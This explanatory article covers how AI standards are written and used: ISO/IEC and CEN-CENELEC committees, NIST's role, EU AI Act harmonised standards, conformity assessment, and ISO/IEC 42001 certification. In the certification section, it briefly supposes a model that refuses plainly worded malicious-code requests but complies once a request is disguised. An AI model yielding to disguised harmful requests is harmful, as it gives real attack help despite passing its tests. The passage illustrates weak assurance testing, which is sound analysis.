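# Technical standards bodies in AI testing and assurance

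## Standards bodies and AI assurance: who does what

A standards body is an organisation in which interested parties agree on technical documents that set out definitions, requirements and test methods. Such bodies have long done this for water pipes and electrical plugs, and they have had a committee for artificial intelligence since 2017. Their work is relevant to AI safety because developers make claims about their systems that few outsiders can check. Assurance means giving those outsiders justified confidence in a claim through tests, audits or documents.

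Suppose a developer states that "this model gives no useful help with cyberattacks". A bank or regulator that wants to rely on this claim first has to define its terms. "Useful" could mean that the model helps a beginner, or that it saves a professional intruder a week. The comparison could be with working alone, or with using a search engine and last year's models. "This model" could mean the product with its refusals and filters switched on, or the model without them. Once people agree on the terms, someone has to choose a test method, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use.

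The tester also has to be competent, which is harder to judge when a test finds nothing. An unskilled tester who fails to get a dangerous model to produce an attack reports much the same result as a skilled tester who examined a harmless model. Outsiders need to see the result, with enough detail about the model version and the procedure to know what it covers. Different organisations supply the agreed terms, test methods, competent testers and published results, and much of the confusion about AI standards comes from mixing up these organisations.

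### The organisations

Two international bodies matter most. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electrotechnical subjects, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers nearly everything else except telecommunications, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*. Both cover information technology, so they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1. JTC 1's AI subcommittee, SC 42, first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its members are national standards bodies, and the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. Other organisations take part as liaisons, which ISO says include the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

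The European Union recognises three European standards bodies: CEN for general standards, CENELEC for electrotechnical standards and ETSI for telecommunications standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts SC 42 documents when they are suitable and writes new ones when European law or policy calls for something different.

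Most people take part in standards work through a national body such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). Experts who want to help draft a JTC 21 standard apply through their national body, which also gathers comments within its own country. For example, BSI's AI committee, ART/1, invited comments on BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a proposal for a European technical report. The label on a British standard often shows which bodies wrote, adopted and published it. In BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, the letters show that ISO and IEC wrote the text, the European bodies adopted it (EN) and BSI published it in Britain (BS).

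The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association rather than a federation of countries. It publishes its own standards, of which the Wi-Fi family is the best known, and holds liaison status with SC 42.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, not a standards body, despite its name. A 1995 statute, described in NIST's *Conformity assessment*, gives the agency the job of coordinating the standards and conformity assessment work of federal, state and local government. NIST staff contribute to the committees of standards bodies. The agency also publishes its own guidance, which does not need the agreement of a committee of national delegations.

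Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test particular models and report what they find, which none of the standards bodies does. A standards body writes documents that anyone may apply to any number of systems. It agrees the text by consensus, which takes time and tends to favour what many parties can accept. Testing institutes do not need consensus, but each finding applies to one model at one date, and their work depends heavily on access, which developers usually grant by voluntary agreement.

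One unit of NIST works on both standards and testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity named first. The same page reports a completed assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download.

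Combining testing with writing test methods is useful because people who run tests every week know which methods work. The centre also has duties that an ordinary laboratory does not. NIST says these include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and working for US dominance of international standards. Foreign readers may reasonably take these duties into account when they read the centre's results.

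### From a test result to a certificate

Evaluation means measuring what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, by a stated procedure. For the cyberattack claim, a tester might give the model fifty attack tasks and count how many it completes. The nearest term in standards work is "testing". *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), sharply distinguishes testing, which produces information, from deciding whether a requirement is met, which can draw on that information. If the model completes four of the fifty tasks, that count is the evaluation result. Someone must still decide whether it amounts to "no useful help", and repeating the test will not settle that.

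Answering that question takes a specified requirement. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The objects of assessment include products, processes, persons, organisations and claims, so the developer's sentence about cyberattacks could itself be assessed. A usable requirement might be that novices who have the model complete no more of the fifty tasks in a week than similar novices without it, within a stated margin of error. ISO/IEC note that the result can be negative. But an assessment cannot start from the word "useful" alone, because nobody has specified what would count as useful.

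NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* distinguishes four parties in checking whether requirements are met: a first party, generally the supplier; a second party, generally the buyer or user; a third party, independent of the other two and with no interest in their dealings; and government, which has a special role where regulation is involved. If a developer checks its own model and states that it meets the requirement, the statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity, a type of declaration that has its own international standard. Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers generally use it where the consequences of failure are low, where suitable penalties exist for selling a faulty product, or where someone can take the product off the market. A claim about cyberattacks does not fit the first condition well, because the consequences of failure can be serious. If the model is open-weight,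 meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the claim also fails the last condition, because nobody can recall the copies.

Certification is the same kind of statement made by a third party. An independent certifier would review the evidence on the cyberattack claim, decide whether the requirement is met and, if so, issue a certificate that names the model version and the requirement. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, although companies often describe themselves as "ISO certified".

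Accreditation assesses the bodies that do the testing and certifying. An accreditation body would examine whether the laboratory that ran the fifty tasks is competent to run them, with suitable staff and procedures that give valid results; it would not examine the model. Laboratories are usually assessed against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors attest to their own compliance with a further standard, and that many also submit to peer assessment, in which accreditation bodies inspect one another. The system therefore has no supreme authority at the top. Accreditation is generally not compulsory. ISO advises buyers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

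The whole chain already works for many products sold in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires that products used in workplaces meet safety requirements, recognises private laboratories to test and certify them, holds those laboratories to both ISO/IEC 17025 and 17065, and audits them afterwards. Repeat checking of this kind is called surveillance, which means redoing part of the assessment, at intervals or on samples from the market, so that an old certificate stays valid. Surveillance would matter a great deal for AI because developers change their models often, and a buyer can learn little about the version running in June from a certificate for the March version.

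Assurance covers all of this and more. A certificate can give an outsider justified confidence, but so can a well-described test that no certifier has reviewed. A certificate can also mislead if the requirement behind it is too narrow. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element isn't enough for confidence in electrical safety. A test of the cyberattack claim would have the same flaw if its tasks covered writing malicious code but not finding the weak points in a network.

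### Terminology, management and test methods

The term "AI standards" covers different kinds of document, and what a standard can contribute to the cyberattack claim depends on which kind it is.

Terminology standards define words. SC 42's main one is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI concepts and terminology. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* describes it as a common vocabulary for people with different interests in the technology and a base for writing other standards. ISO normally sells its standards, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that SC 42 supported a request to make this one free at a meeting in Berlin in April 2023. A shared vocabulary can stop a developer and a buyer from using "model" for different things, but it doesn't give them a way to measure an AI system.

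Management standards describe how an organisation should run itself. Carnahan and Phelps define a management system as the way an organisation manages the interrelated parts of its business to achieve its objectives, and cite ISO 9001, on quality, as a familiar example. The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, would require the developer in the example to have such things as assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and records that an auditor can read. An audit suits these requirements because the evidence is in documents and interviews. The auditor could find everything in order even if no one had tested the model by asking it to attack something.

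Test-method standards specify how to measure something. SC 42 has produced ISO/IEC 24029-2, on assessing the robustness of neural networks by formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves when its inputs vary, rather than testing a sample of inputs. In 2019 it also agreed to ballot a project on measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers, systems that sort inputs into categories. Neither addresses the cyberattack claim. *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft from the NIST centre, is more relevant. NIST is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from having the model, which is roughly what "useful help" was supposed to mean. However, the draft is an agency's guidance, and no standards body has agreed to it.

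A test method does not itself set a pass mark, though one document may contain both. In the primer's example, a standard for water pipes sets the pressure that a pipe must withstand and includes a test of whether a sample does. This is a performance standard, so the manufacturer can choose the material. A design standard would prescribe copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which would rule out a steel pipe that worked just as well. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. The advice seems sound for AI, where techniques change faster than committees can revise a standard, but a standard that prescribes nothing about how developers build the system depends entirely on how well its test measures performance.

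### Voluntary until someone refers to them

No standards body can compel a developer to follow its documents. ISO (2019) applies this principle so strictly that its drafting rules don't allow a standard even to require or recommend that users obey the law. Its guidance marks as unacceptable a draft sentence saying that the contents of a first-aid box "shall comply with national legislation", and replaces it with the factual statement that national legislation gives the required contents. ISO's reasoning is that the law binds people anyway and takes precedence over standards, so an instruction to obey the law in one standard might suggest that users of other standards need not.

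Compulsion to follow a standard comes from outside the standards body, when someone with power over the developer, such as a legislature or regulator, refers to the standard. US rules on children's products, for instance, require independent third-party testing and are enforced partly through civil and criminal penalties. European law uses a gentler mechanism for AI. When the European Commission cites a harmonised standard (one that it requested from the European standards bodies) in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, and public authorities bear the burden of disproving it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider may still prove compliance in another way, but without the presumption. The Commission first cited a standard under the AI Act in October 2026, for quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La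 Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

A contract can have the same effect between private parties. ISO observes that in some industries certification is a legal or contractual requirement. Government buyers can use contracts in this way on a large scale. US federal policy already directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their conformity assessment procedures, and purchasing agencies can own a conformity assessment scheme and so decide what suppliers must show and who must check it. A ministry buying an AI system could therefore attach a test method and a pass mark to the sentence about cyberattacks, and accept only bids that include a report from an accredited laboratory. It could do this without a new statute on AI, provided a suitable test method existed.

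## How AI standards are written and how European law relies on them

The national bodies in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, have to agree on a text several times before ISO and IEC publish it. They divide the work into a preliminary stage, in which an idea matures, followed by proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication stages. The same sequence appears in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), the rule book of SC 42's parent committee.

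### From proposal to publication

A project begins as a proposal, and the national bodies that participate in the committee have about three months to vote on it. ISO requires a majority in favour and at least five members that actively support the work and nominate experts. A widely supported proposal can therefore fail because too few members will provide experts.

The nominated experts form a working group and write a working draft. They serve in a personal capacity, though an employer usually pays for their time. The national bodies then comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it until there is no sustained opposition on any important point. Standards bodies call this consensus, and it does not require unanimity.

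At the enquiry stage, every national body has twelve weeks to vote, including those that do not sit on the committee. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the only votes come from 30 participating members, with 23 for and 7 against, the draft passes. If ten other national bodies also vote and four of them oppose it, 11 of the 40 votes are negative and the draft fails, although more than three quarters of the participating members who voted supported it. If the enquiry leads to technical changes, a final ballot of eight weeks follows with the same thresholds.

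The process usually takes about three years. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a committee that starts work on a test for today's models will publish it several generations later.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI shows how SC 42 has dealt with this. ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, as a technical specification. Committees use this lighter type of document for subjects that are still changing, and it needs a two-thirds vote in the committee but no enquiry among all national bodies. The ballot on the final draft ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and the document came out on 3 November. During those five months, which were only the final part of the project even on this faster track, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

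Part 2 adapts an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. A tester starts from a system's risks and chooses test practices and techniques to match. For a system that screens loan applications, one risk might be that the training data come from a period with different interest rates, so the tester would include recent cases and compare their error rate with that of older ones. The document helps testers choose and organise such tests, but it doesn't supply the loan cases or set a maximum error rate.

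SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), a notice from a testing and certification company, presents part 2 as the start of the series. SC 42 was still drafting the other parts when part 2 appeared:

| Part | Subject | What it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | How to choose and organise tests according to risk (published November 2025) |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | How to use formal methods, simulation and evaluation to check a system |
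| 7 | Red teaming | How to run tests in which the testers act as adversaries |
| 8 | Prompt-based text-to-text systems | How to assess the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text |

Parts 7 and 8 come closest to addressing the claim in the opening example, that a model gives no useful help with cyberattacks. Even there, a committee has good reason to standardise only the procedure, which leaves someone else to supply the tasks. Instructions for recruiting red-teamers and recording their attempts can stay useful for several generations of models. A fixed list of fifty attack tasks may be too easy by the time the slow balloting process ends, and developers can train on it once it is on sale.

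### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to shorten the early stages. Jesse Dunietz, who leads the agency's AI standards group, says in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST did this because stakeholders had repeatedly told it that they needed standards on some topics as soon as possible and that the work needed expertise from a much wider range of people. These wishes usually conflict, since more participants mean more comments to resolve.

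NIST collects comments before a committee exists. Staff gather views on a topic, publish a full preliminary draft, revise it and then, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), submit it to a standards body. The committee can then start from a complete draft. Anyone can take part by email, without joining a national committee or travelling to meetings. NIST also accepts marked-up documents and lists of concerns, and organisations can hold listening sessions for people who prefer to speak.

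NIST chose two topics, testing and documentation. It released an outline of the testing draft (NIST, 2025) and accepted comments until 12 September 2025. But the documentation draft was the first to appear in full, in July 2026. It contains guidance and templates for developers to use when describing their models and datasets to the public, and NIST accepted comments on it until 16 September 2026.

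The first zero draft took sixteen months from the launch of the pilot to an initial public version, and it had not yet gone to a standards body. A working group that accepts the text could save a year of drafting, but the enquiry and approval ballots would take as long as before, and national delegations may want to reopen choices made by an American agency. So far, zero drafts seem better at widening participation than at speeding up the process.

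### The European request

The European Union depends on standards more heavily than the United States does, because its product laws set essential requirements and leave the technical details to European standards. The European Commission traces this method to the "New Approach" of 1985. The AI Act uses it for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit or policing. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but a company that sells software for sorting job applications needs more specific criteria to test its product against.

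The Commission starts the process with a formal request to the European standards bodies. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the adopted text. Experts appointed by national bodies write the drafts in the working groups of JTC 21, the joint AI committee. Each draft then goes through a public enquiry, a formal vote of the national bodies, and ratification. The Commission then assesses the standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

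Commission officials sit in on the drafting but don't write or vote. Seven were registered as observers and counsellors when the Commission replied to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts at once. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

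The officials worked from a checklist that they will use again for the final assessment. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A standard for the strength of a cable can meet all three requirements. This is harder when the legal requirement concerns discrimination or an acceptable level of risk, because leaving no room for choice then means deciding what the law accepts.

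### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the best-known attempt to find out who takes these decisions. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), it counted 143 members of JTC 21 and reported that more than half represented companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten came from civil society. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, require consultants to name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

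The Commission responded with a different count, taken from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because "independents" could include consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as corporate, and because the questionnaire covers only the members who answered it.

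Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. A code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the complainant that its department for digital policy held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive agendas and minutes directly. But it told the Ombudsman that five staff of the AI Office unit could log in to JTC 21's folders. The EU right of access covers documents that an institution holds, so whether it covers the files in those folders depends largely on whether being able to open a file counts as holding it.

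The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical experience and that companies will be the main users of the result. This is a sound argument for including AI developers, but it has little bearing on how many should take part or whether the public should know who they are.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. The complainant has the stronger argument on publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission replied to that request only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

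Civil society groups do have some roles in this work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness task group, the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and Small Business Standards convenes the group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The EU pays these three organisations and an environmental coalition about €4.2 million a year in total for standards work in all fields. But in the same reply, the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still hold them back. A small charity may have only one person covering all EU technology policy, so it would struggle to assign an employee to JTC 21 for three years as a large company can.

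National bodies, not companies, vote on the finished standard, which limits what any firm can push through. But by the time they vote, the working group has already discarded the alternatives, and a delegation with no specialist in bias testing is unlikely to write a new clause.

### Value judgements in technical form

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. Better attendance would not resolve their concern that a private committee would make choices people normally expect from legislators or courts.

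The planned standard on bias shows what they mean. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified by the employer's measure. A system that makes no mistakes selects 50 men and 30 women. To select 40 of each, it has to turn away ten qualified men and accept ten women who fall short of the measure. An engineer can calculate the selection rates and the error rates, but which should be equal depends on other questions, including whether the employer's measure itself reflects past discrimination.

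A standard could specify one measure of fairness and a permitted gap, so that the committee makes the choice. It could also let the provider choose the measure, though the provider has a commercial interest in the result. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) propose a middle option in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*. Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the use of the system would decide what trade-off to accept. In the hiring example, the provider would have to publish both rates for men and women, and an employer, works council or regulator could object.

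This seems the most workable option, although it depends on readers who have the power to act on the figures. A rejected applicant, for example, can't do much with a table of error rates. The Commission responds to the wider objection by saying that elected institutions keep control. The Commission checks each standard against the law before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can later lodge a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. These safeguards would catch a standard that plainly contradicts the Act. They are weaker against a standard that adopts one of several defensible definitions of fairness, because the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

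The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve more of civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more open procedures. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman sided with the Commission on its legal duties and answered the complainant's demand for openness only with suggestions, which do not bind CEN or CENELEC.

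### Citation in the Official Journal and the paywall

The presumption of conformity that comes with citation extends only to the essential requirements that the cited standard covers, under Article 40 of the AI Act as the European Commission restates it in its 2025 request. For example, a provider that follows a cited standard on logging cannot rely on it if a regulator doubts the quality of the training data.

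In 2016, the EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a case that began with defective building material in Ireland, that harmonised standards form part of EU law because their citation has legal effects, even though private organisations write them. The ruling raised a question about price, because standards bodies sell their documents and a citizen may therefore have to pay to read part of the law. ISO, for example, charges 159 Swiss francs for part 2 of the 42119 series.

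Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in case C-588/21 P. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the rule of law requires that people can read the law that applies to them. The ruling concerned access on request, and the Court did not decide that harmonised standards have no copyright.

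Many European standards reproduce ISO and IEC texts, and in late 2024 the two bodies took the Commission to the General Court over the free release of harmonised standards that contain their material. Sales help to pay for the secretariats and meetings behind each document. Without that income, the money would have to come from governments, membership fees or the companies that already send the most experts. Free access could therefore make the problem of participation worse.

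This is a good argument for replacing the income with public money, but a less convincing one for charging for access to the law. The case for a paywall is much stronger for a purely voluntary document such as 42119-2 than for a text the Commission has cited.

The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards once they are cited, but it reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, so no overriding interest requires their release, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from Anjinho to the Commission's president, is more cautious. It says the Court did not rule on documents from the drafting process, so the question remains open. On either reading, people can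 obtain a cited standard but have much more trouble finding out who argued for it.

### The planned standards by number

JTC 21 has spread the Act's requirements over several standards. The letters "prEN" mark a draft, which becomes an "EN" on publication.

| Number | Subject | AI Act article | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in July and cited in October |
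| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent to enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry began on 28 May; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Not cited by mid-October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Enquiry began on 7 May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Not cited by mid-October |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Not cited by mid-October |

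The quality management standard is the furthest along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for how AI system providers in any sector define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it through an implementing decision. The first presumption of conformity under the Act thus concerns how a provider runs its business, and most of the standards on the behaviour of the AI system itself are still to come.

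The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, because the Commission found that its purpose and its definition of "risk" differed from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruiter could manage its legal and reputational risks well under ISO's definition while its software continued to reject good candidates unfairly.

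### Why the standards are late

The original request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, and JTC 21 missed it for every standard in the table. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the logging enquiry, which began more than fifteen months later. The cybersecurity enquiry started more than eight months late, according to the entry for *prEN 18282*, and the quality management enquiry started only seven weeks late, according to the entry for *prEN 18286*.

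The delay has several apparent causes. The committee began work while legislators were still changing the Act, and it had to write new standards where international ones were unsuitable. The February 2025 review then exposed gaps when the drafts should have been almost finished. The experts also had to agree on how to test for harms to fundamental rights, and product standards offered few examples to follow.

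In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to catch up. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins approval at the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. When the Commission defended the process to the Ombudsman, it pointed to the enquiry as the stage at which any stakeholder can read a draft and comment. Under the accelerated procedure, however, an outsider's objection at that stage may be correct and still have no effect on the first version, which providers will use when the law begins to apply.

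The quality management standard appears to have gone through a formal vote after all, since CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* records that one closed on 11 June 2026. The standard still moved quickly once it reached enquiry, and came out about six months before the date forecast in the draft's catalogue entry, the end of January 2027. The other standards may therefore also come out earlier than forecast, though standards bodies have more experience with quality management than with the other subjects.

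The Commission also wants to change the wider European standardisation system. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports October 2026 proposals to make it faster and give smaller companies more influence. The proposals come too late to shape most of the texts that JTC 21 is now finishing.

### The new dates

The Act's main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when no cited standard existed. EU legislators postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delayed standards as one reason in its second recital, along with the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, and concludes that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*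 (2026) dates the law's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

Stand-alone high-risk systems in the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment and education, must now comply by 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, has until August 2028. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

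The new timetable is still tight. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 as planned and its citation takes equally long, providers will have roughly three months to adapt before December. That is probably enough for a company that already keeps careful logs, but one that has to redesign its system would need to start from the draft, whose details may change.

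### What applies when no standard is ready

Once the new dates arrive, the law applies even if a standard is missing. In that case, providers have to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity, which is hardest on small companies because they have less money for lawyers and testing.

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. The Commission writes these technical requirements itself, and they create the same presumption of conformity as the standards. They would be free to read, and a public institution would be accountable for their value judgements. However, they would lack some of the industry knowledge that standards committees collect, and the AI Office would have only months to write requirements that JTC 21 had not finished after years of work.

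In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. Guidance can explain what regulators expect, but it creates no presumption of conformity. The power in Article 41 may be most useful as a threat, since it gives a committee a reason to finish if it knows the Commission can replace its work.

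For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the Act provides a code of practice. The standards in the table concern high-risk systems, so they largely do not cover a developer's claim that its model gives no useful help with cyberattacks. Independent experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published the final text in July 2025. The European Commission has endorsed it, and developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

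The code was faster to produce because its drafters did not need the agreement of national standards bodies. It is also free to read. But signatories get less legal protection, because following the code does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, including help with cyberattacks, but leaves much of the choice of test to the developer. A future harmonised standard could narrow that choice, if a committee can agree on a method that is still useful by the time voting on the standard ends.

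## What certification against an AI standard shows

AI developers can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds this certification. Anthropic had to set up a management system, a certifier had to audit it, and an accreditation body had to check the certifier, but no outside body had to test Claude.

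### What the developer prepares

A developer that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. A control might be a rule that a named manager must read the safety tests and approve each release. The standard lists controls in an annex, and the developer records which ones it applies and why it leaves out the rest. The developer then audits itself, and senior managers review the results.

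The standard has to suit both a hospital that buys one diagnostic tool and a company that trains large language models, so it leaves many decisions to the organization using it. In slides comparing the standard with the EU's requirements, BSI (2026) describes the standard's requirements as process-level and its controls as selectable. A developer could decide that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable if its model refuses nine out of ten plainly worded requests for malicious code. It could then run that test before every release and keep perfect records. Because the standard sets no refusal rate, the developer could meet it even if the model complies as soon as someone disguises the request.

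A more ordinary failure is a system that is documented but not followed. Staff may fill in the risk assessments shortly before an audit, while the engineers decide what to release without using them.

### What the certifier inspects

The certifier checks whether the company's management system works as described. It follows the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which apply to all management system certificates, including those for quality and environmental management. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for the rest of the audit. They then interview staff and trace samples through the records. For example, an auditor might pick one model release and ask for its risk assessment, test report and manager's approval.

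If the auditors find a major failure to meet the standard, the company must correct it before the certifier issues a certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the two years between full audits.

These general rules do not require an auditor to know anything about machine learning. SC 42 therefore wrote a supplement for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It adds requirements on conflicts of interest and auditors' competence, and a mandatory annex on audit time. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this certification market is new and so needs its own competence criteria. The annex probably matters as much as the rules on competence, because the developer chooses and pays the certifier,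 and a certifier that offers a shorter audit can charge less.

Even a careful audit can miss problems, because auditors see only a sample of the records. They may also lack the knowledge to judge what they see. An auditor with a background in quality management may accept a red-teaming report because it has the right headings, whereas a security specialist would notice that the testers stopped after one afternoon.

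### Who checks the certifier

Accreditation bodies work under another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. UKAS is Britain's national accreditation body, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does the same work in the United States. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures, its auditors' qualifications and a sample of its audit files. Its assessors also watch the auditors carry out real audits. If the assessors are satisfied, the body accredits the certifier to issue certificates against a particular standard.

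UKAS was still running its first accreditation project for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2025, almost two years after the standard was published. It reported that it was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including BSI and the American firm Schellman, were close to finishing, and twelve more had applied. UKAS had also set up a technical committee to define "what good looks like" in AI certification. While the profession is still working out those criteria, it is much harder for an accreditation body to judge the quality of an AI risk audit than to notice an unqualified auditor or a skipped interview.

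Accreditation also does not examine the AI system directly. The assessors judge the auditor's work, and the auditor judges the developer's procedures. If the developer's cyberattack test is too easy, both can do their jobs competently and still miss the problem.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB. ISO and IEC published 42006, the AI-specific rules for auditors, six months after the announcement, so the final version didn't exist when Schellman did the original audit. Auditors could apply it in the later surveillance audits.

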